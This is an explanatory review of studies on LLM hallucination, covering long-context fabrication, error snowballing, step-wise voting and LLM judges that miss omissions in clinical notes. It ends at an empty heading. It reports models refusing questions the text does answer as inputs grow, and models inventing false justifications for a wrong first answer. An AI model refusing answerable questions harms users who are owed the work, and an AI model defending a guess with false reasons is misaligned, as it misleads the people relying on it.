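In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used RIKER to test 35 open-weight models, processing 172 billion tokens in total. At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about 25% of these questions. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.2%, which rose to 3.2% at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, no tested model stayed below 10%, and the best, Qwen3 Next 80B, fabricated 10.25% of answers. These figures use whichever of four temperature settings gave each model its lowest rate. (Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice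 of words.)

The result at 200,000 tokens depends partly on which models could accept inputs that long. Only 11 could, and GLM 4.5 was not among them. The effect of length also varied by model. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000, while Qwen3 Next's rose from 7% to 10%. Seven of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens fabricated less at the longer length.

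A model that is good at finding facts may still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each correctly answered about 90% of questions about a single document. When the answer was missing, Llama fabricated one 50% of the time and GLM 3% of the time.

Eliav also asked about facts missing from the Book of Veyra, and the models fabricated nothing in 5,760 responses, at lengths up to 512,000 tokens. As the text got longer, however, the models more often refused to answer questions that it did answer. In one set of questions, Eliav stated a false figure and asked whether it was right, for example that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the book gave 412,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to answer at 2,000 tokens but refused 90% of the time at 128,000, the longest input it received. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000. Gemini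 3.5 Flash refused less often, 35% of the time at 256,000 tokens and 25% at 512,000. The models accepted the false figure in at most 8% of responses under any condition.

If a hospital's model did the same, it would list the creatinine value as missing when the record contains it. That omission would be visible, so staff could check it.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Roig | Eliav |
|---|---|---|
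| Models | 35 open-weight | Three proprietary, two open-weight |
| Models tested above 128,000 tokens | 11 | 2 |
| Text | Leases, sales reports and staff evaluations | Entries on fictional star systems, guilds and creatures |
| What was missing | The person or company itself, or an optional detail | A fact about something in the book |
| Temperature | Best of four settings | Provider's default |
| Response scored as correct | "Unknown" or "not applicable" | Declining to answer |
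| Fabrication | At least 10.25% at 200,000 tokens | None at any length |

The studies disagree even about short inputs, so length cannot explain the conflict. The median model in Roig's study fabricated a quarter of its answers at 32,000 tokens, while Eliav found no fabrication at 16,000 or 64,000. Temperature is also an unlikely explanation, because Roig chose the most favourable temperature for each model, which should have made fabrication look less common.

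Model choice could explain much of the difference, since fabrication rates in Roig's study ranged from 1% to 78% at 32,000 tokens. Roig tested no proprietary models, and those may fabricate less. But Eliav's two open-weight Qwen models also fabricated nothing at up to 128,000 tokens, while every Qwen model in Roig's study fabricated some answers. Eliav identifies the two models only by size, so they may be newer versions than the ones Roig tested.

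The questions may also differ in difficulty. In the Book of Veyra, all entries of one type have the same attributes, so a question about a missing attribute probably asks for something no similar entry contains. In Roig's documents, a pet deposit missing from one lease may appear in another, and a model could copy it from there. RIKER's questions also specify the form of the answer, such as "only the number", which may make a model more likely to give a number.

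Both studies also give full marks for declining to answer when the information is missing, so a model that refused every question would appear never to fabricate. Eliav acknowledges that the result cannot distinguish a model that checked the text from one that refused by default. Default refusal is unlikely to be the whole explanation up to 64,000 tokens, because the same models correctly answered nearly every question about facts that were present. It is a more plausible explanation near a model's limit. In the longest portion, three quarters of Claude Sonnet 5's recall errors on one layout were refusals.

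Failure to find the fact cannot fully explain the refusals either. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled nearly every fact when Eliav asked for it directly, but it refused 70% of the questions containing a false figure.

Eliav's evidence is also narrower than it appears, because the 5,760 responses cover only about 120 different questions, repeated across models, layouts and runs, and only 960 of them came from inputs above 128,000 tokens. Roig's figures also vary between studies. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next fabricated 41% of answers in the 2025 study and 7% in the 2026 one. Roig attributes the 2025 figure to that study's small number of questions.

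Neither researcher ran the other's questions, so it is unknown whether the models or the questions caused most of the difference. The cause of the refusals is also untested. Eliav suggests that models refuse when uncertain because developers now train them to avoid confident errors. Comparing a model before and after that training would test this. If both versions refused equally often, a weakness in how models handle text near their limits would be the more likely cause.

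### Copying a fact after reasoning

A model's own reasoning also becomes part of its context and can make the original input harder to use. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave small models a long list that paired numbers with random strings of characters. In one version, the prompt supplied a number and the model had to copy the matching string. In the other, the model first had to solve an equation to get the number. With lists of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied the right string 81% of the time when given the number and 27% of the time after solving an equation.

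To rule out errors caused by solving the equation wrongly or forgetting the answer, Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which the model had found the right number and stopped it just as it began to look up the string. They then inserted the number again, along with the exact characters that came before the string in the list. Llama only had to copy what followed, but it did so correctly in 41% of cases.

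Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the reasoning interferes with copying because it contains text similar to the list. They did not test this directly, but the length of the reasoning is an unlikely cause. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B wrote only about 240 more tokens when it had to solve an equation, yet its accuracy fell from 82% to 48%. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller in frontier models.

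In the patient example, a model could work out that it needs the creatinine result from March and then write down a different number. A separate call that only had to copy the March result might avoid this, because its context would not contain the earlier reasoning.

Whitecross and Rahimi instead trained models to quote the input as they reason. When the model signals that it is about to quote, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the model's context. On problems like those in the experiment, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 23% to 98% with short inputs and from 8% to 86% with long ones. The model can still quote the wrong passage, so training also rewarded it for choosing relevant ones. Because of this reward, and because training included this type of problem, the quoting rule may not account for all of the gain.

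### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

If reasoning can interfere with copying, models that reason at length might hallucinate more often. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews growing evidence from studies that they do, but their findings conflict on the role of training. Developers usually train a reasoning model first on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

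Yao and colleagues (2025) found that using both stages can reduce hallucination, while using only one tends to increase it. Li and Ng (2025) found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after the first stage. They argue that rewarding only the final answer gives the model little guidance on intermediate steps and keeps its choices uncertain during training, which can push it towards wrong answers.

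Other studies in the review found that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to abstain, even when a question has no answer. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. In contrast, Eliav observed refusals, so the effect probably depends on what a developer rewards.

Reasoning for longer before answering does not reliably make a model's answers more factual. Hu and colleagues describe several studies in which accuracy rose as models reasoned for longer, then fell when the reasoning became excessive. Wrong answers often came with longer reasoning than right ones, but this does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since models may write more when a problem is hard.

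## How does one wrong step lead to more, and can very small steps prevent it?

A model's output becomes part of its context, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Suppose a model screening the patient misreads the date of a heart attack. It may invent details to support the wrong date. It may use the date in later calculations, which then come out wrong even if the arithmetic is right. It may also make more mistakes about things unrelated to the heart attack. Researchers have observed all three effects, and a remedy for one does not always work for the others.

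### Defending an early answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. They used 500 questions of each of three types: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before showing any working. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly.

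Zhang and colleagues found that after ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, they always went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9,677. When the researchers checked the other false claims in this way, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called this effect snowballing, because the first error led the models to make further errors they would not otherwise have made.

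Their explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, too little to test a large number for factors before writing the first word, so that word is often a guess. Once the model has written "no", they say, it continues as it was trained to, with text that fits the context, which is usually a reason for "no".

The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because the right answer to the deciding check was always "no". A model that generally tended to answer "no" could have passed without knowing the fact.

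Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They got every senator question right, and they got at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. But snowballing persisted in the remaining errors. In about 95% of GPT-4's wrong answers, the reasoning contained a claim that GPT-4 could recognise as false. Raising the temperature made little difference.

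The order of the output therefore matters. A prompt that asks for the verdict on a patient first and the reasons second makes the model more likely to guess and then give reasons that support the guess. Models that reason in writing before they answer avoid this problem, but they can still make mistakes early in their reasoning.

### Snowballing in newer models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for such mistakes in two versions of Qwen3-4B, using 2,500 questions. When a final answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step. If that step got a fact wrong, the larger model wrote a separate question about the fact, which the small model answered without the surrounding reasoning. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model answered this question correctly. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since a model that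 gets a fact right only half the time will often get it right on a second attempt.

Errors also often carry over into later steps. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 label more than 200,000 reasoning steps from three small models. In an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 14% of steps introduced an error, but at 28% of steps the reasoning so far rested on an error. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 39% and 59%. Claude considered whether the final answer was right when labelling the steps, which may have made it more likely to find errors when the answer was wrong.

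*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how much one false claim raises the risk of the next. Qwen3 models of four sizes wrote long answers on open-ended topics, and a Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported.

Difficult topics could produce the same pattern. A model that knows nothing about an obscure person will write many false claims in a row, even if none of them causes another. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by keeping only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, since the supported claims show that the model knew something about the topic. The table gives the results for those responses.

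| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Topic difficulty explained much of the raw effect. Without the restriction, the ratio for the largest of these models was 2.85 instead of 1.71. The restriction does not fully control for difficulty, because a model may be accurate about a person's career but not their childhood, and its false claims will then cluster in the passage about childhood.

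The smallest model was wrong 74% of the time even after a supported claim, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the difference in percentage points also grew with model size, from 6 to 21, so this limit does not explain the whole trend.

Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, despite the paper's title. Across six Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest to 75% in the largest. But larger models got worse by a greater proportion over the course of a response. Relative to its rate at the start, the rate of unsupported claims at the end was 14% higher in the smallest model and 153% higher in the largest.

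Later fabrications can also be harder to detect. One common method samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, assuming that a model gives varying answers when it is unsure. Chakrabarti found that this signal was about 30% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The models wrote from memory with thinking mode off, so the figures may not apply to a reasoning model that has the patient's record in its context.

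### Planting errors in the history

If two consecutive claims are false, the first may have caused the second, or both may have the same cause. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by deliberately inserting errors.

The task is deliberately simple and requires no planning or knowledge of the world. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57.

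In tests of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without written reasoning, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. The models were almost always right when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. They had more trouble keeping a running total, and the most trouble doing all three at once.

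To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an old error forward did not lower its accuracy.

Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost no such loss. But as the share of planted errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to err more once its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples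 in a prompt, so wrong totals in the history act as examples for the model to continue.

Thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before each answer, removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trains models to complete the task instead of continuing the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help because the model works out each turn afresh. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, without this kind of training, did not remove the effect.

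Self-checking had mixed results. When prompted to verify their previous total before each turn, Gemma 3 models were more accurate at first. But the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Shortening the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B could continue for longer when the software kept only the most recent turns, and it did best with the fewest. This is close to making a new call for each step, and is possible here because each total depends only on the previous one.

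Self-conditioning probably also affects more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because judging whether an agent's step was a mistake is often subjective.

### When thinking may not be enough

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found a large effect in stronger models. They put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and then asked for a solution. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, even though Gemini had thinking turned on, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

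Thinking may have helped in one study and not in the other because the tasks differed. In the running-total task, the old answers are totals from earlier turns, and the model has to work out a new one. Nam and colleagues planted a wrong answer to the same question the model had to solve, so the model could repeat it. Gemini's limited thinking allowance may also have contributed to the difference.

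Training can reduce the problem. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations that contained artificial mistakes, and these models did 43% to 60% better with bad contexts than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A user can avoid the problem with less effort by asking again in a new session.

### Carrying a wrong value forward

A new session does not help if the next step depends on a value that is already wrong. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied this with a task whose parts could be scored separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 short records in each of 20 runs. For each record, it had to copy a code, add two numbers and state how many records it had processed so far. It also had to mark the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

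The model never lost count in 8,000 steps, and its errors in copying and adding stayed fairly steady, at about 0.4% of steps. But the rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. These later errors were missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, and new codes wrongly marked as duplicates. The model did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier.

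However, the model lost count in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, and all 20 runs carried the wrong number forward. The model still added one each time, so it made no new mistakes of the kind that Sinha and colleagues measured, and greater accuracy on later steps would not have corrected the count.

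Stating the true count before every record corrected the model's count within two steps in all 20 runs. The same reminder also kept irrelevant text from making the model lose count. Over 200 steps, no run lost count with the reminder, while 15 of 20 did without it and 19 of 20 did with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later lost count again.

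These reminders came from a program that had the right answer. A developer can easily write such a program to count records, but not to determine the true date of a heart attack from clinical notes.

### One call for each of a million steps

If errors do harm by staying in the context, a developer can remove nearly all of the context and correct each step before starting the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this.

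The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

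MAKER handles each move separately. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the position that results. Ordinary code passes the chosen position to the next step and discards everything else the model wrote.

For each move, the system makes repeated calls with the same prompt and counts each answer as a vote, until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. It discards responses that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again instead of repairing them. In the experiment, responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed average accuracy. But discarding suspect responses did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes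 were both wrong, which are the steps where voting is most likely to fail.

With *k* = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without a single error.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each vote at a step is independent of the others and goes to the right answer with probability *p* or to the only wrong answer with probability 1 − *p*.

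Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it must contain *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer ahead by *k*, and its probability is *p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ, whatever the value of *w*. Each sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such mirror image, so the totals have the same ratio:

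P(wrong answer wins) / P(right answer wins) = ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ

One answer eventually wins, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Therefore:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the result for a model that has a 99% chance of getting each of the 1,048,575 moves right.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the run | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
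|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4 takes about a third more votes and increases the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. At this accuracy, each one-vote increase in the lead makes a wrong choice about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded with *k* = 3 because it was right more often than in this example. A lead of three gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect run if the model gets fewer than about 0.36% of moves wrong.

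As the first row shows, splitting alone would not have solved the puzzle. Small steps help because they make voting practical. Two responses often match exactly when each contains one move, but almost never when each contains 1,000. The formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive implies that, for the same *k*, a 99% accurate model would need about 2.7 times as much computation with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000. The formula assumes that the computation for each call is proportional to the number of moves in it, so it ignores the computation that larger calls save by repeating the rules and strategy less often.

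Other pipelines also benefit from early correction. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a four-stage pipeline in which a false fact could pass from one call to the next and end up in a polished conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect the errors fell by 21 percentage points over the four stages. Using the same tools to check the text at each handover instead of once at the end reduced the survival rate of hallucinations by 42 points.

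### What very small steps require

MAKER depends first on a known decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step and gave the model a strategy that determines every move. They say this tests execution, not insight, which would include finding the strategy. Much real work lacks such a plan. For example, a programmer looking for the cause of a bug chooses each test based on the last result, and cannot list the steps beforehand. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose ways to divide a problem and vote on them. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, but they do not settle whether some important problems are infeasible to divide into small enough steps.

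The method also needs a compact state, meaning a short description of everything needed for the next step. The positions of 20 disks fit easily into a prompt. Serval's duplicate task has no compact state, because recognising a repeat requires the full list of earlier codes, which keeps growing. When Serval supplied that list before each record, the model made fewer errors with duplicates but lost count in all 20 runs. A long contract poses a similar problem, since a late clause may depend on the exact wording of any earlier one.

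Models might learn to condense their context into a short summary. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) is based on the idea that a model reasons more reliably when its context is short. The proposed method compresses the context and trains the model to imitate its own behavior with a short context. But a summary may omit something that a later step needs.

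Finally, the errors must be largely independent, and at every step the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one. In a trial on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both of two separate runs, which suggested that voting would work. But a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting makes things worse when a model usually gets a step wrong. If the right answer has a 30% chance against a single rival, it wins the vote 7% of the time with *k* = 3 and 3% with *k* = 4. One such step among a million would probably ruin the run. *DIANOIA* (2026) makes the same point about majority voting in general, which loses its advantage as errors become highly correlated. This may be one reason Sinha and colleagues gained little from voting in the running-total task. They gave Gemma 3 12B as many tokens for extra votes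 as it would have used for step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning helped far more. When each turn contained two words, the model nearly always failed without reasoning, so most of the votes were wrong.

Errors can depend on one another even when the steps are known, as in tax decisions. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides determining value-added tax into five parts: classification, jurisdiction, rate, exemption and reverse charge (whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller). A wrong classification can bias the other four decisions. Voting on the classification would help if the error were random, but not if a misleading product description led most of the votes to the same wrong category.

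Patient screening has a known decomposition, because the hospital has a list of 13 rules. It hardly needs a compact state, since the verdict on one rule seldom depends on the verdict on another. It is less certain that the model's errors will be independent. If a note records a heart attack as "4/12 ago", British medical shorthand for four months ago, a model that misreads this as a date in December will probably do so in most of its calls, and the wrong reading will then win the vote.

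## Why are missing steps harder to catch than invented ones?

Voting can correct a wrong answer to a step, but it cannot supply a step that no call attempted. A developer can add a call in which a model reviews the finished output, but such reviews catch invented content much more often than missing content.

A reviewer can check a creatinine value in a draft summary against the patient's record. But if the draft leaves out a drug allergy, the reviewer has to work out from the record what the draft should have included, which means repeating much of the original task.

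*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. Let *S* be the set of items an answer key should contain and *K* the set it does contain. Suppose the reviewer can always tell whether a named item belongs in *S*. The reviewer will then find every invented item by checking each item in *K*. A missing item is not in *K*, so the reviewer must think of it before checking it. Two possible versions of *S* that agree on everything in *K* look the same until the reviewer names an item on which they differ, so the reviewer cannot be sure that nothing is missing unless it tests every possible item outside *K*.

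The argument applies to people as well as models, but only when the reviewer does not know how many items to expect. The hospital has a list of 13 rules, so a program can easily detect a missing verdict, but there is no such list of the important facts to expect in a patient's record.

### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on an easier problem, in which the model could see the complete original. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software, then gave the model both versions and asked which lines were missing. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing.

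A simple program could solve the task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 42%. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on software changes. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they may have been easier to spot partly because they looked out of place even without the original.

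Most current language models draw on earlier text through attention, which gives more weight to some positions in the context than to others as the model produces each token. The proposed explanation is that an inserted line occupies positions that can receive weight, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited version. To test this, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

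The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Thinking mode raised Gemini's score from 64% to 71% and Claude's from 67% to 70%, but it added about 8,000 tokens per task.

### Reviewing answers and reasoning

Reviewers seldom have a complete version to compare with. Chen and colleagues made answer keys based on WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. Each key listed the words that can express a certain meaning. They added two wrong words to some keys, removed two correct words from others and left the rest unchanged, then asked models which words to remove and which to add.

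Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the planted extras but recovered only 10% and 15% of the deleted words. The 72-billion-parameter model recovered 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to each complete key, compared with 1.2 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Some of these additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

A second experiment removed this uncertainty by showing GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model caught 94% of the extra items in the keys and 64% of the deletions, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the unaltered keys and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extras and 9 for deletions, and the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A reviewer like this removes wrong items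 more reliably than it restores missing ones, so repeated reviews can make a key more accurate without making it complete.

The evidence on missing reasoning steps is weaker. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gave four small open models worked solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether the answer followed. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a deleted step and 2% of intact ones. The other three showed no clear difference in how often they flagged the two errors. A judge can also reasonably pass a solution if the missing step is easy to infer.

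People can also find missing steps harder to catch. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each read one model-written chain of reasoning about a moral situation. They reported an error in 66% of the chains with invented details and 69% of those with contradictions, but in only 39% of those with omissions. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound chains.

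### Judging clinical notes

The most detailed study of undetected omissions uses notes that AI scribes draft from conversations between doctors and patients. A common check on these notes is an LLM judge, a second model that compares the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges detect what a note leaves out. The researchers did the study at Composo, build evaluation tools commercially and designed one of the methods they recommend, but they released their prompts, test data and most of the judges' verdicts.

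The test required notes with one known error. Fox and colleagues could not use clinicians' existing notes as an answer key, because all 98 they audited differed from their transcripts in some important way. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, and repaired the note to include them. They then removed one fact, or added or altered something. This produced 500 pairs of a flawed note and its repaired version. The main evaluation used 495 of these pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The pairs included 112 different repaired notes.

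The eight judge designs were the combinations of three two-way choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the results combined.

Discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5. In practice a hospital has only one version of each note, so the table also shows how often each design flagged individual notes.

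| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
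| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. With false alarms kept below 10%, no design flagged notes with omissions much more often than clean notes.

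Fox and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is characteristic of machine judges, citing a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But the participants in Park and colleagues' study did show the asymmetry, so it probably depends on the task as well as the reviewer.

### Why rewording and voting failed

Asking about completeness mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note, whether or not a step was missing. When the yes/no judge was asked once, detection rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking eight times hardly changed either rate. Extra votes add no information when they all answer the same vague question. Fox and colleagues argue that "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for.

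One wording change did improve detection by Composo's own production judge, which had been instructed that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the instruction only deleted. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, still above the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues set for practical use.

They also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. None of the gains carried over to new notes. But one of the winning prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The judge couldn't do this within the search's limits, which were no reasoning and at most 1,024 tokens per answer.

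Park and colleagues had more success with rewording. When they asked models to find errors in the moral reasoning, describing the possible types of error in the prompt raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions detected 90% of them but also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning chains. Rewording may work better there because a missing premise in a short argument is easier to reconstruct than a missing fact from a whole consultation.

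### Listing the facts, then checking each one

The instruction GEPA found replaces one open question with many specific ones, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" When a list of things to check already exists, such as the hospital's 13 rules or a grading rubric, the model can start checking immediately. Otherwise it must write the list first, and the check will miss any fact the list omits.

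Models can be worse at listing items than at judging them. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 67% when Chen and colleagues asked it to list the words that fit a rule, and 93% when it judged the words one at a time. With reasoning, it scored 98% on both. Extracting facts from consultations also worked well in a test by Fox and colleagues. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down, not counting three consultations whose lists failed a quality check.

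Giving a judge a list of facts helps it detect omissions, but requiring a separate verdict on each fact helps more. On a set of notes held back from the prompt search, a plain judge had a discrimination of 0.57 for omissions. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.63, and requiring a verdict of present or absent for each fact on a similar list raised it to 0.79.

How the system combines the verdicts also matters. Each note has about 38 facts, so one omission barely changes the average. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and flawed notes covered 92.9%. Fox and colleagues did better by flagging any note that lacked a fact graded as critical. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of notes with an omission, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

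The benchmark may favour this approach because Fox and colleagues also built it by listing facts from transcripts. They respond that a cruder system, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, had a similar discrimination of 0.80. But that system also treats an omission as an item missing from a list of facts. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. The doctor agreed with the pipeline every time, but was also a co-author of the paper.

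### One pipeline against one call

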